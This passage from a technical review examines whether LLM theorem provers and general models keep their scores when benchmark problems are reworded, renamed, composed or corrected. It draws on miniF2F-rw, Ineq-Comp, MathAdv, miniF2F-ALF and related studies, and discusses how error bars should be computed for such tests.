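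The textbook formula for this increase is √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the formula gives √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8, which makes the 100 variants equivalent to about 13 independent questions. The increase in Qiu's data was larger, about 3.5 times, mainly because the formula ignores the limited number of templates.

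Error bars that treat the variants as independent are therefore too small. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found the same problem in two established benchmarks. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the usual one for a benchmark that poses the same questions in several languages, and three times the usual one for a reading test with many questions about each passage.

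The remedy is to resample by problem. For a benchmark with 244 seeds, a computer draws 244 seeds at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn seed includes all its variants and attempts. The computer calculates the gap for this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This works well only if there are enough seeds. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the standard formula usually makes error bars much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact test is safer for a set as small as 30 reworded problems.

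The range from resampling shows how much the gap might change with other problems of the same kind. For the size of the gap on one fixed benchmark, only the randomness of the attempts matters. Olejniczak and colleagues report margins, usually about one point, on their scores for random variants. These show how much a score depends on which variant of each problem they drew. They don't allow for the choice of problems, so a reader can't use them to judge whether other problems would show the same gap.

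Noise in the seed's estimated success rate also matters, because it affects the comparison with every variant. With a success probability of 0.5 and 64 attempts per version, the average of 12 variants has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, but the seed's estimate has a standard error of 6.3. The difference between them has a standard error of 6.5 points. Making 256 attempts at the seed instead of 64 would reduce this to 3.6 points, while adding more variants would hardly help.

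### Humanity's First Exam

Requiring success on every version can lower a score sharply, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside formal proof, on 544 questions that most people can answer. More than half include a picture. In one of these, the task is to count the coffee mugs without steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout.

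Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that four randomly chosen answers to each of the four questions in a family are all correct. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance for that question is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), and the family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions. The score is so strict that one mistake in a model's 24 answers to a family lowers it from 1 to 1/3, because the chance for that question falls to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15.

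| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to one question correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Most of the fall in the last column comes from multiplying probabilities. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the chance of four correct answers to a question averages 93.8%, and 0.938⁴ is about 77%, slightly below the actual score of 80.5%. A low family score therefore doesn't show that a model is sensitive to wording. A model with a 95% chance of success on every version would be perfectly invariant, but it would get all 16 answers right only 44% of the time.

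On the same data, the gap is much smaller when measured as seed minus average variant. Among the top 12 models, the chance of four correct answers differed between seeds and variants by at most 4.5 points. Kelly and colleagues also found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only some of the time.

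Kelly and colleagues kept a seed or variant only if at least one model in a trial group had failed on it, so the scores don't estimate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after question collection had ended. Unlike equivalent formal statements, the variants can have different answers from the seed, and they have no equivalence certificates.

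The clearest difference within a family is on a spatial reasoning question. On one variant, 15 of the 18 models failed, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions in the family together had only 11 wrong answers out of 324. Chance can't explain such a difference, but the first variant may be harder.

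## Tests with renamed and certified equivalent statements

Renaming a variable is the mildest change to a formal statement, and a competent prover should prove the renamed statement just as often. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested a more drastic renaming, which also changed the names of the theorems a prover cites in its proofs.

### The Natural Number Game with random names

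Li started from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which the player builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. The problems are easy. Solving them takes a basic level of proficiency with Lean, according to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025). Li used 68 of them, on topics such as addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities, and replaced the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with random strings. Here is a typical theorem before and after, with random names made up for this illustration:

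```lean
theorem add_left_comm (a b c : ℕ) : a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) := by
  rw [← add_assoc, add_comm a b, add_assoc]

theorem qZ4w (a b c : Kp) : zu a (zu b c) = zu b (zu a c) := by
  rw [← vT9, rMx a b, vT9]
```

Both proofs regroup the terms, swap a and b, and regroup again. A model whose training data often includes `add_comm` can reproduce the first proof from memory. For the second, it has to identify which earlier theorem allows the swap.

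This kind of renaming removes knowledge that a prover could legitimately use. Li's prompts listed all the definitions and earlier theorems the models needed, but finding the right theorem in a list is harder than remembering its name, so some loss of accuracy is excusable. Renaming Mathlib in the same way would put provers at a much greater disadvantage, because its 285,000 theorems would not fit in a prompt.

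Li used six noise levels, λ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At each level, a program replaced each character of a name with probability λ^2.5 (about 2% at λ = 0.2, 28% at λ = 0.6 and 100% at λ = 1) and also inserted and deleted some characters. Each of five models attempted every theorem five times at every level, for a total of 340 attempts per model per level.

Li plots the accuracies but does not give their values, so the only numerical evidence is the p-values. Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce differences among the six levels at least as large as those observed.

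| Model | Type | p-value, accuracy | p-value, response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.1573 | < 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Prover with reasoning | 0.3077 | < 0.0001 |

Li concludes that the two general models rely on familiar names and that the other three can reason without them, but the p-values don't support such a sharp division. After Holm's correction for testing five models, GPT-4o's p-value rises to about 0.10, so only Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a clear loss. The larger p-values also don't establish that the reasoning models lost nothing. If a model proves 80% of the theorems, the difference between its scores at two noise levels has a standard error of up to 3 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of a few points.

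The loss also didn't grow steadily with the noise. Partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones, and Li suggests that the recognisable fragments misled the models.

All five models took longer to answer when the names were random. Li explains this by saying that the models had to search more or reconstruct the meaning of the unfamiliar terms. Part of the delay may have a simpler cause, since random strings usually take more tokens to write than ordinary words. Li measured the time from sending a query to receiving the answer, which would include both effects.

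Renaming can also lower a model's accuracy on tasks with no theorem names to memorize. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the output of computer programs before and after the names in them are changed. On ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, the share of correct predictions fell from 85.7% to 76.1%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest solutions, it fell from 85.4% to 71.2%, even though the typical variable name there is about two characters long and reveals little about the program. These losses are harder to excuse than those in Li's test, because a program's output doesn't depend on what its variables are called.

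### How miniF2F-rw was made

The benchmark miniF2F-rw, by Olejniczak and colleagues, changes the statements but not the library. It contains 5,726 variants of the 488 problems in miniF2F, or about 12 per problem, with 2,922 in the validation half and 2,804 in the test half.

GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, wrote the variants. Olejniczak and colleagues instructed it to produce between 5 and 15 for each seed, to keep the meaning exactly the same, and not to substitute known values into other parts of the statement. They asked for a mixture of simple and less simple changes, such as these:

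```lean
a = b        →   b = a
2 * x = y    →   y = x * 2
x ^ 3        →   x * x * x
a / b = c    →   a = c * b         -- if b is not 0
12 ∣ m       →   m ≡ 0 [MOD 12]
```

The instructions required, for example, at least three variants of each problem with powers written out as repeated multiplication, and at least two with divisibility claims turned into congruences or the reverse. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 renamed the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of the variants.

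This produced more than 7,500 candidates for about $14.50 in total. Manual filtering and certification removed about a quarter of them.

Each of the three main provers then made 64 attempts at every variant, or about 366,000 attempts in all. The seed score is the ordinary benchmark score, with all k attempts made on the original wording. The variant score uses k attempts at a single randomly chosen variant of each problem. Olejniczak and colleagues averaged this score over 20,000 random selections.

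### Provers without reasoning

All three provers did worse on the variants. The two versions of Goedel-Prover, SFT and DPO, are named after their training methods. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores are percentages.

| Prover | Half | Seed, pass@8 | Variant, pass@8 | Gap | Seed, pass@64 | Variant, pass@64 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Validation | 57.7 | 51.6 | 6.1 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 3.9 |
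| Goedel-Prover-SFT | Test | 51.7 | 47.4 | 4.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 2.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Validation | 58.6 | 53.9 | 4.7 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 2.7 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | Test | 52.9 | 49.5 | 3.4 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Validation | 78.4 | 71.1 | 7.3 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Test | 61.7 | 59.7 | 2.0 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |

We can check whether the seeds did better by luck. The variant score has a standard deviation of about 1 point across selections, so if the original wording were no different from the variants, the seed score would usually fall within 2 points of the average variant score. At pass@8, five of the six seed scores are about four to seven standard deviations above that average. The sixth, for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the test half, is 2.2 standard deviations above it, which is borderline.

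The same model has the largest gap in the table, on the validation half. It proves 75.3% of the validation problems with 64 attempts at a random variant, but 78.4% with only eight attempts at the seeds. Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to wordings that influenced the choice of the final model during development, but this is one of several possible explanations.

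Wording can matter a lot even when the average gap is small. If a prover always succeeds on half the variants of a problem and always fails on the other half, eight attempts at one random variant will produce a proof half the time, while one attempt at each of eight different variants will almost always produce one. An invariant prover would have the same chance of success with either method.

With one attempt at each of eight variants, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 77.2% on the validation half and 64.0% on the test half. These scores are 6.1 and 4.3 points higher than its scores with eight attempts at one variant. So its success probability varies considerably between variants, even on the test half, where the average variant is only slightly harder for it than the seed.

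### Problems that go from no proofs to all proofs

The most extreme cases come from a different part of the same study. On several problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed in all 64 attempts at the original statement but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 of 16 attempts at a reworded version. If two statements had the same success probability, the chance of 0 successes in 64 attempts on one and 16 in 16 on the other would be less than one in 10 quadrillion, which is too small for the result to be explained by searching for striking examples.

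A program generated these rewordings while the prover was being tested, and they aren't part of miniF2F-rw. The program applied up to two library lemmas to each expression or ran tactics such as `simp` and `norm_num`, then kept the seven versions that looked most familiar to the prover. Nobody removed versions that were easier than the original, so in some cases the program may have done part of the proof.

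Even then, the failure still counts against the prover, because it could have started its own proof with `simp` or the same lemmas. A competent prover would do so at least occasionally in 64 attempts.

The drop from 62 successes to 13 on the two statements about 20 + 4 · 4ⁿ is less extreme than the jump from 0 to 16, which may involve some simplification. But it is probably better evidence that success depends on wording, because neither wording simplifies the problem much.

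### Provers with reasoning

Olejniczak and colleagues also tested three reasoning provers, with 32 attempts per statement:

| Prover | Half | Seed, pass@1 | Variant, pass@1 | Gap | Seed, pass@32 | Variant, pass@32 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Validation | 68.8 | 65.2 | 3.6 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 1.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Test | 58.9 | 56.0 | 2.9 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 0.8 |
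| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Validation | 67.4 | 62.7 | 4.7 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Test | 58.0 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 2.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | Validation | 61.9 | 57.6 | 4.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 0.8 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | Test | 55.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 0.6 |

The seeds score higher than the variants in every row. With one attempt, the gaps are at least 3.5 times the standard deviation of the variant score, so luck in the selection does not explain them. With 32 attempts, most of the gaps are too small to distinguish from luck, mainly because pass@32 hides gaps on the easier problems.

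Olejniczak and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes provers more robust to rewording. The best evidence for this would come from the same model with and without reasoning, and they tested only one model both ways. These are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B at pass@8:

| Half | Mode | Seed | Variant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Without reasoning | 78.4 | 71.1 | 7.3 |
| Validation | With reasoning | 78.1 | 75.9 | 2.2 |
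| Test | Without reasoning | 61.7 | 59.7 | 2.0 |
| Test | With reasoning | 71.0 | 68.5 | 2.5 |

Reasoning removed most of the gap on the validation half but made no real difference to the gap on the test half, so the suggestion is only partly right for this model. Reasoning seems to have removed the unusually large advantage of the validation seeds.

Reasoning does not improve the score on the original validation problems, but it raises the score on reworded versions by 4.8 points. Someone who tested only the original wording would conclude that the extra computation does not help on this half of the benchmark.

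With one attempt, the reasoning provers succeed on a random variant 92–95% as often as on the seed. A prover that undid each rewording 95% of the time would have about the same average loss, so the difficulty of converting variants back to the seed could nearly explain the remaining average gaps.

Scores on individual problems vary more than the overall score. When the program picks a new variant of each problem, the pass@1 score of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B on the test half changes by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation). Averaging over 244 problems shrinks such changes by a factor of √244, or about 16, so the typical standard deviation among the variants of a single problem is about 11 points. Some of this is noise from having only 32 attempts per variant, but roughly 6 points would remain even with the largest possible allowance for noise. The provers always solve some problems and never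 solve others, whatever the wording, so the spread on the remaining problems must be larger.

### How the choice of variants affects the gap

The manual filter removes variants that make a problem easier, which lowers the average variant score and so widens the gap, but it also removes needlessly complicated variants, which narrows it. Olejniczak and colleagues don't report how many variants the filter removed for each reason, so it's hard to tell which effect is larger.

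The filter also required judgement. The variant with (x + 2)² in place of x² + 4x + 4 passed, but someone else might have rejected it. Most such decisions probably have little effect on the average, but they could greatly affect the result for a particular problem.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 helped to produce the certificates, which may bias the results in its favour. Requiring certificates also favours close rewordings. The model had only eight attempts at each part that simple tactics couldn't prove, so miniF2F-rw contains few variants whose equivalence is hard to prove. The gaps in the tables are therefore between statements that an ordinary prover can convert into each other. This makes the gaps harder to excuse, but they provide little evidence about more distant rewordings.

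People wrote the seeds and mostly followed the usual conventions, such as x³ instead of x · x · x and S.card = 2 instead of 2 = S.card. The quotas forced GPT-5.4 to break these conventions repeatedly when writing the variants. A random variant is therefore less conventional than a second person's statement of the same problem would be, so the gap between seeds and variants may exaggerate the difference between two human wordings.

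This objection applies less to the differences among the variants, since GPT-5.4 wrote all of them. Provers should also still be able to handle such variants, because turning x · x · x back into x³ takes one routine step. But the objection does make the average gap a less reliable estimate for people who write their own statements conventionally. Having several people formalise each problem independently would give them a better one.

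The published scores also combine all kinds of rewording, such as swapped equations and rewritten powers. They don't show how much renaming contributes, because GPT-5.4 renamed variables only in statements it had already changed in some other way. The dataset is public, so others could compare the kinds of change, but to isolate renaming they would need new variants that differ from the seeds only in their variable names.

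### Later tests and the leading provers

No published test appears to have used certified variants on the strongest provers of 2026, such as Axiom Prover. The closest later test of Lean provers is Yuan and colleagues' MathAdv benchmark of August 2026, which included GPT-5.4 and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2. Its reworded problems look substantially different from the originals, so they are much looser variants than certified ones.

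Repeating the miniF2F-rw experiment on a leading prover would also require harder problems, because miniF2F is now too easy to show much of a gap. Equivalence certificates would probably be harder to produce for those problems.

*FormInv* tested nine general models on questions about theorems, reworded in ordinary language. The standard versions of the theorems had been checked in Lean. On 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the standard wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on 41.9% when the wording changed, and DeepSeek V3 on 4.7%. But each theorem had about six rewordings. If one wrong answer among the six counts as a change, a perfectly invariant model with a 95% chance of success on every wording would change its answer on about 26% of the theorems.

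The same work shows the risk of using rewordings without certificates. When a program generated paraphrases by varying the connecting words, 47% of them had the wrong meaning. In MathCheck, an earlier benchmark, the checks found four faulty paraphrases among 129 groups, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

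## Tests with looser reformulations

Every variant in miniF2F-rw comes with a certificate, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a prover's lower score on it. Other tests change more than the wording. Some double a problem's length, alter its numbers or replace its central concept. A prover may score lower on these variants only because they are harder, so we have to check what stayed the same before interpreting the score.

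### Inequalities with duplicated or squared variables

*Ineq-Comp* (Zhao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from 75 inequalities no harder than introductory olympiad problems. One third follow from the AM-GM inequality (the average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean), one third from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the rest from other standard methods. Each original inequality has a Lean proof and two variants. The Type I variant repeats the inequality with new variables, then multiplies or adds the two copies. The Type II variant replaces the variables with expressions such as their squares.

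In the following example, the Type I variant comes from the benchmark, and the Type II variant is made up to match it:

```lean
-- seed
(x y z : ℝ) (h₁ : x + y + z = 3) (h₂ : x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0) :
    x * y * z ≤ 1
-- Type I
(x y z a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : x + y + z = 3) (h₂ : x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0)
    (g₁ : a + b + c = 3) (g₂ : a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0) :
    x * y * z * a * b * c ≤ 1
-- Type II
(x y z : ℝ) (h₁ : x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 3) (h₂ : x > 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ z > 0) :
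    x^2 * y^2 * z^2 ≤ 1
```

The seed is true because x, y and z average 1, so their geometric mean is at most 1, and therefore their product is too.

Each variant follows from the seed in a few steps. For Type I, the seed gives xyz ≤ 1 and abc ≤ 1, and we can multiply them because both products are positive. For Type II, we apply the seed to x², y² and z². In this example, the seed follows just as easily from either variant. We get it by setting a = b = c = 1 in the Type I variant, or by applying the Type II variant to the square roots of x, y and z.

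A variant doesn't always imply its seed. If the seed covers all real numbers, replacing each variable with its square leaves only the non-negative cases. For example, x² + y² ≥ 2xy becomes x⁴ + y⁴ ≥ 2x²y². But a prover that can prove the seed only has to derive the variant from it, which is a short step whether or not the variant implies the seed.

The provers still did much worse on the variants. These are the pass@32 scores on the AM-GM problems, in percent:

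| Prover | Seed | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0 | 58.6 | 52.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4 | 11.7 | 45.2 |
| STP | 59.1 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6 | 0.4 | 14.0 |

With 25 seeds, each problem is worth 4 percentage points, but most of these gaps are far larger than that. They also appear on the other seeds. On the Cauchy–Schwarz problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B falls from 64.6% to 33.0% on Type I and 35.0% on Type II.

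The losses on Type II are hard to excuse, because replacing each variable with its square throughout a proof of the seed usually gives a proof of the variant. For example, the hint `sq_nonneg (x - y)` becomes `sq_nonneg (x^2 - y^2)`.

Type I variants take more work to prove than their seeds, so some drop in success is reasonable. A prover that proves the two halves separately has to succeed twice in the same attempt. If it proves the seed with probability s and the halves are independent, it proves both with probability s². This makes it much less likely to succeed on variants of hard seeds, but it can't explain Goedel-Prover-SFT's results. A prover that succeeds on a seed in only 3% of attempts would prove both halves in 0.09% of attempts, which gives it a 94% chance of doing so at least once in 3,200 attempts. Goedel-Prover-SFT proves about 12 of the 25 AM-GM seeds within 32 attempts, so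 we would expect it to prove most of their Type I variants within 3,200 attempts, but it proved only one.

More likely, it doesn't split the problem at all. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the models gave the inequality to `nlinarith` with a list of squares and hardly ever used AM-GM or Cauchy–Schwarz by name. This works for three variables, but with six there are many more products for the tactic to combine. In one published proof, Goedel-Prover-SFT treats a four-variable product as a single problem, and its comments don't mention that the product has two independent halves. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to break problems into subgoals, which may be why its performance drops much less than the others' on the AM-GM Type I variants.

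Some models found the right plan but didn't carry it out. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model, informally reduced one Type I problem to its seed, then wrote a Lean proof that applied `nlinarith` to the whole inequality.

More attempts help, but the gaps remain. With 3,200 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proves 96% of the AM-GM seeds, 84% of the Type I variants and 76% of the Type II variants. A gap also appears with InternLM2.5-StepProver, a next-tactic prover that uses best-first search. With its largest budget, it proves 44% of the AM-GM seeds and none of their Type I variants.

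Zhao and colleagues also combined pairs of different seeds, for example by adding or multiplying them or by taking the larger of the two sides. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 22 of 100 such problems in 128 attempts, and the other whole-proof provers proved fewer than eight each. With the same number of attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proves about 74% of the individual seeds, so it should be able to prove both parts of roughly 0.74² ≈ 55% of random pairs. But it would have to prove both parts in a single attempt and also join them. Joining different inequalities can be harder than joining two copies of one, so these results are weaker evidence than the Type I and Type II scores.

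### Supplying the seed's proof

A prover might fail on a variant because it can't prove the seed or because it can't get from the seed to the variant. To separate these causes, Zhao and colleagues put the seed's complete Lean proof in the prompt and told the model it could rely on the proof. To use the result, the model still had to include the seed's proof in its answer.

They ran this trial only on general-purpose models. Here are the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with reasoning and 128 attempts, in percent:

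| Seeds | Variant | Without the seed's proof | With the seed's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-GM | Type I | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| AM-GM | Type II | 26.1 | 44.0 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Type I | 32.6 | 84.0 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Type II | 22.1 | 40.0 |
| Other | Type I | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| Other | Type II | 29.4 | 60.0 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the models continued to struggle, and conclude that the weakness lies in combining known results. The scores stay well below 100%, but in five of the six rows the proof raised them by more than 17 points. A large part of the difficulty was therefore in proving the seed's inequality or in setting out the argument in valid Lean, not only in combining known results.

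The AM-GM Type I variants are the exception, because the proof made a difference of less than one problem there. For these problems, the conclusion of Zhao and colleagues seems right, at least for this model. The tests of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no baseline, so we can't tell how much the proof helped them.

The trial is similar to the method suggested earlier for estimating how hard a conversion is, in which the prover is given one statement as a known theorem and has to derive the other. The trial would be more useful if run on specialised provers such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2. If such a prover derived nearly every variant when given its seed, its low scores without the seed would mean that it rarely tries to find it.

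### Training on composed problems

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether Goedel-Prover-SFT could learn to combine inequalities from examples. They generated thousands of composed problems from the 25 AM-GM seeds and had another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write proofs with the seeds' proofs as a guide. They kept the proofs that Lean accepted and mixed them with some of the prover's earlier training data. (The main text and the appendix disagree about the number of problems, giving 15,000 and 5,000.)

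These are the pass@32 scores before and after training, in percent:

| Seeds | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-GM (in training) | Seed | 48.6 | 89.8 |
| AM-GM (in training) | Type I | 0.4 | 33.2 |
| AM-GM (in training) | Type II | 14.0 | 14.7 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Seed | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Type I | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Type II | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Other | Seed | 47.0 | 37.7 |
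| Other | Type I | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Other | Type II | 24.6 | 4.3 |

The training data included proofs of the AM-GM seeds, so the higher seed score probably comes mostly from memorization. The Type I gain is more interesting, because the prover went from almost never combining two copies of a seed to doing so on a third of the problems. The gain didn't carry over to other seeds, where every score fell. The AM-GM Type II score barely changed, even though the training problems included substitutions.

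So the prover learned to combine inequalities it had seen many times, but not to split an unfamiliar one into parts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that provers can't easily acquire this ability through moderate fine-tuning. That may be true, but a few thousand proofs built from 25 seeds are a very narrow training set, and a broader one might have worked better.

### Expert reformulations in MathAdv

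Ineq-Comp's variants follow fixed recipes. For the MathAdv benchmark, Yuan and colleagues instead asked experts to make 30 university-level problems look substantially different while keeping the underlying mathematical reasoning. A second expert reviewed each new version, so the equivalence rests on expert judgement rather than Lean certificates.

One of their examples concerns the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of the three corners are exactly the points with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. In the new version, the "smallest convex set" that contains the corners replaces the weighted averages. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.)

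Mathlib has a theorem that the smallest convex set containing finitely many points consists of their weighted averages. A prover can use this theorem to convert the new version into the original, although it would also have to adapt to the theorem's exact form. Without the theorem, it has to show that the triangle is convex and that every convex set containing the corners contains the whole triangle. The conversion is therefore much harder than turning x · x · x into x³, so a moderate gap in success rates would be reasonable.

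Yuan and colleagues counted the problems that each of 14 systems solved in only one version:

| System | Only the original | Only the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Six systems with the same counts, including Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4 | 2 |

Of the four remaining systems, one had a split of three to two and the others had equal counts.

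As calculated earlier, the split of six to none is not significant after correction for testing 14 systems. The other splits are weaker evidence (p = 0.125 for four to none, before correction), and GPT-5.4's split of two to one is as even as a split of three problems can be.

Yuan and colleagues put more weight on the overall pattern. Eleven systems solved more problems only in the original version than only in the new one, and none did the reverse. This is weaker evidence than 11 independent systems would provide, because all of them attempted the same 30 problems and several are versions of one another or share a base model. The six identical splits may well come from the same six problems, and would then amount to little more than one result.

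The low success rates limit the test further. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the strongest of the 14, solved 21.9% of the whole benchmark. If the 30 problems are typical, it would solve six or seven of them in their original form, so the six losses could be nearly all the problems it could solve. It would solve neither version of most of the 30 problems, and those problems provide no evidence about invariance. The selection is also lopsided, with 16 of the 30 from probability.

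The gap is probably real for at least some of the systems, since its direction is so consistent and rewording a textbook problem often makes it less familiar. Using more problems that current provers solve about half the time would test this far better than adding more systems.

### Mutated competition problems

MiniF2F-ALF preserves even less of the original problems. Leang and colleagues made it from the 244 problems in the test half of miniF2F by asking a coding agent that runs GPT-5.5 for five mutations of each. Their method includes simplifying a statement, generalising it, proposing a lemma, isolating a step of the proof and rewording the statement. They also changed numbers and variable names. They then used a text-embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, to measure how far each mutation was from the original. They kept the two most distant mutations for each problem,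 which gave 488 statements.

Only one of the five kinds of change, rewording, aims to preserve the content. A simplified problem should be easier than the original and a generalised one may be harder, so even an ideal prover would not have equal success rates on them. Choosing the most distant mutations makes the mismatch larger, though the general theme stays the same.

Leang and colleagues present the benchmark mainly as a check on memorisation. The changes make sense for that purpose, because a prover that has memorised proofs of miniF2F problems should do worse when the numbers change. But to measure the effect of memorisation, we would need to know that the new problems are about as hard as the old ones.

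We would also need to know that the mutated statements are true. Leang and colleagues compiled every statement and had a Claude model judge whether it was well formed, but they don't report a proof of each mutation. A false theorem can pass both checks, because Lean accepts any grammatical statement whose proof is `sorry`.

The reported losses at pass@32 are modest. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B falls 4.5 points, from 88.1% to 83.6%, and Pythagoras-Prover-4B falls 2.9 points, from 86.1% to 83.2%. Leang and colleagues, who trained the Pythagoras models partly on mutated statements, take the smaller loss as a sign that their models are less sensitive to such changes.

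But the 88.1% is the published score of Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, whereas the 83.6% comes from their own run. Their per-problem analysis allows a fairer comparison, because they ran the Goedel models themselves on both benchmarks. Pythagoras-Prover-32B solved 219 of the original problems. Eight of these were problems that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B missed, and the Goedel model solved one that the Pythagoras model missed. It must therefore have solved 212, or 86.9%. The same calculation for the mutated problems gives exactly the reported 83.6%, so the counts seem to come from the same runs. For all four models, the results are as follows, with losses calculated before rounding:

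| Prover | Original | Mutated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.7 points |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 3.3 points |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 points |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 83.2% | 82.6% | 0.6 points |

On these figures, each Goedel model loses less than the Pythagoras model it was compared with. The differences are a handful of problems, too few to show that the Goedel models are more robust, but they weaken the claim that the Pythagoras models are.

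Mutated statements that are false or much harder than the originals could explain all four losses. Every model failed on the same 22 original problems (9.0%) and the same 68 mutated ones (13.9%). At the original rate, about 44 mutations would have gone unsolved. The extra 24 are 4.9% of the benchmark, slightly more than the largest loss in the table. Some of them may be true statements that the provers fail to prove because the numbers are unfamiliar. Someone would have to prove or refute them to find out.

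The two 32-billion-parameter models disagreed at practically the same rate on the original problems (9 problems, or 3.7%) and the mutated ones (17, or 3.5%). Leang and colleagues also cite the rise from 9 to 17 as evidence that mutation makes strong provers easier to tell apart, but the mutated benchmark is twice as large. Across all four models, the share of problems that some solved and others didn't fell from 7.8% to 4.3%.

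### Corrected benchmark statements

A benchmark's statements can also change through corrections. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared each of the 488 Lean statements in miniF2F with its English version and changed more than 300 of them. They found 16 unprovable statements, for instance because of a missing bracket. Many others were easier than the intended problem. Some stated only part of the claim, added a helpful assumption or restricted a claim about all real numbers to the non-negative ones.

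Here the competition problem stays fixed and the formal content changes. The effect on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with 32 attempts on the test half, depends on the kind of correction:

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

Across these three groups, the prover solved a net 12 fewer problems, which accounts for nearly all of its overall decline from 73.4% to 68.1%. The weaker Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 13 of the 45 excessively simplified problems, down from 33.

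A second corrected version restores the original form of the competition questions. If a question had several possible answers, the prover has to choose one and prove it, whereas the old statement revealed the correct answer. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scores 64.4% on this version.

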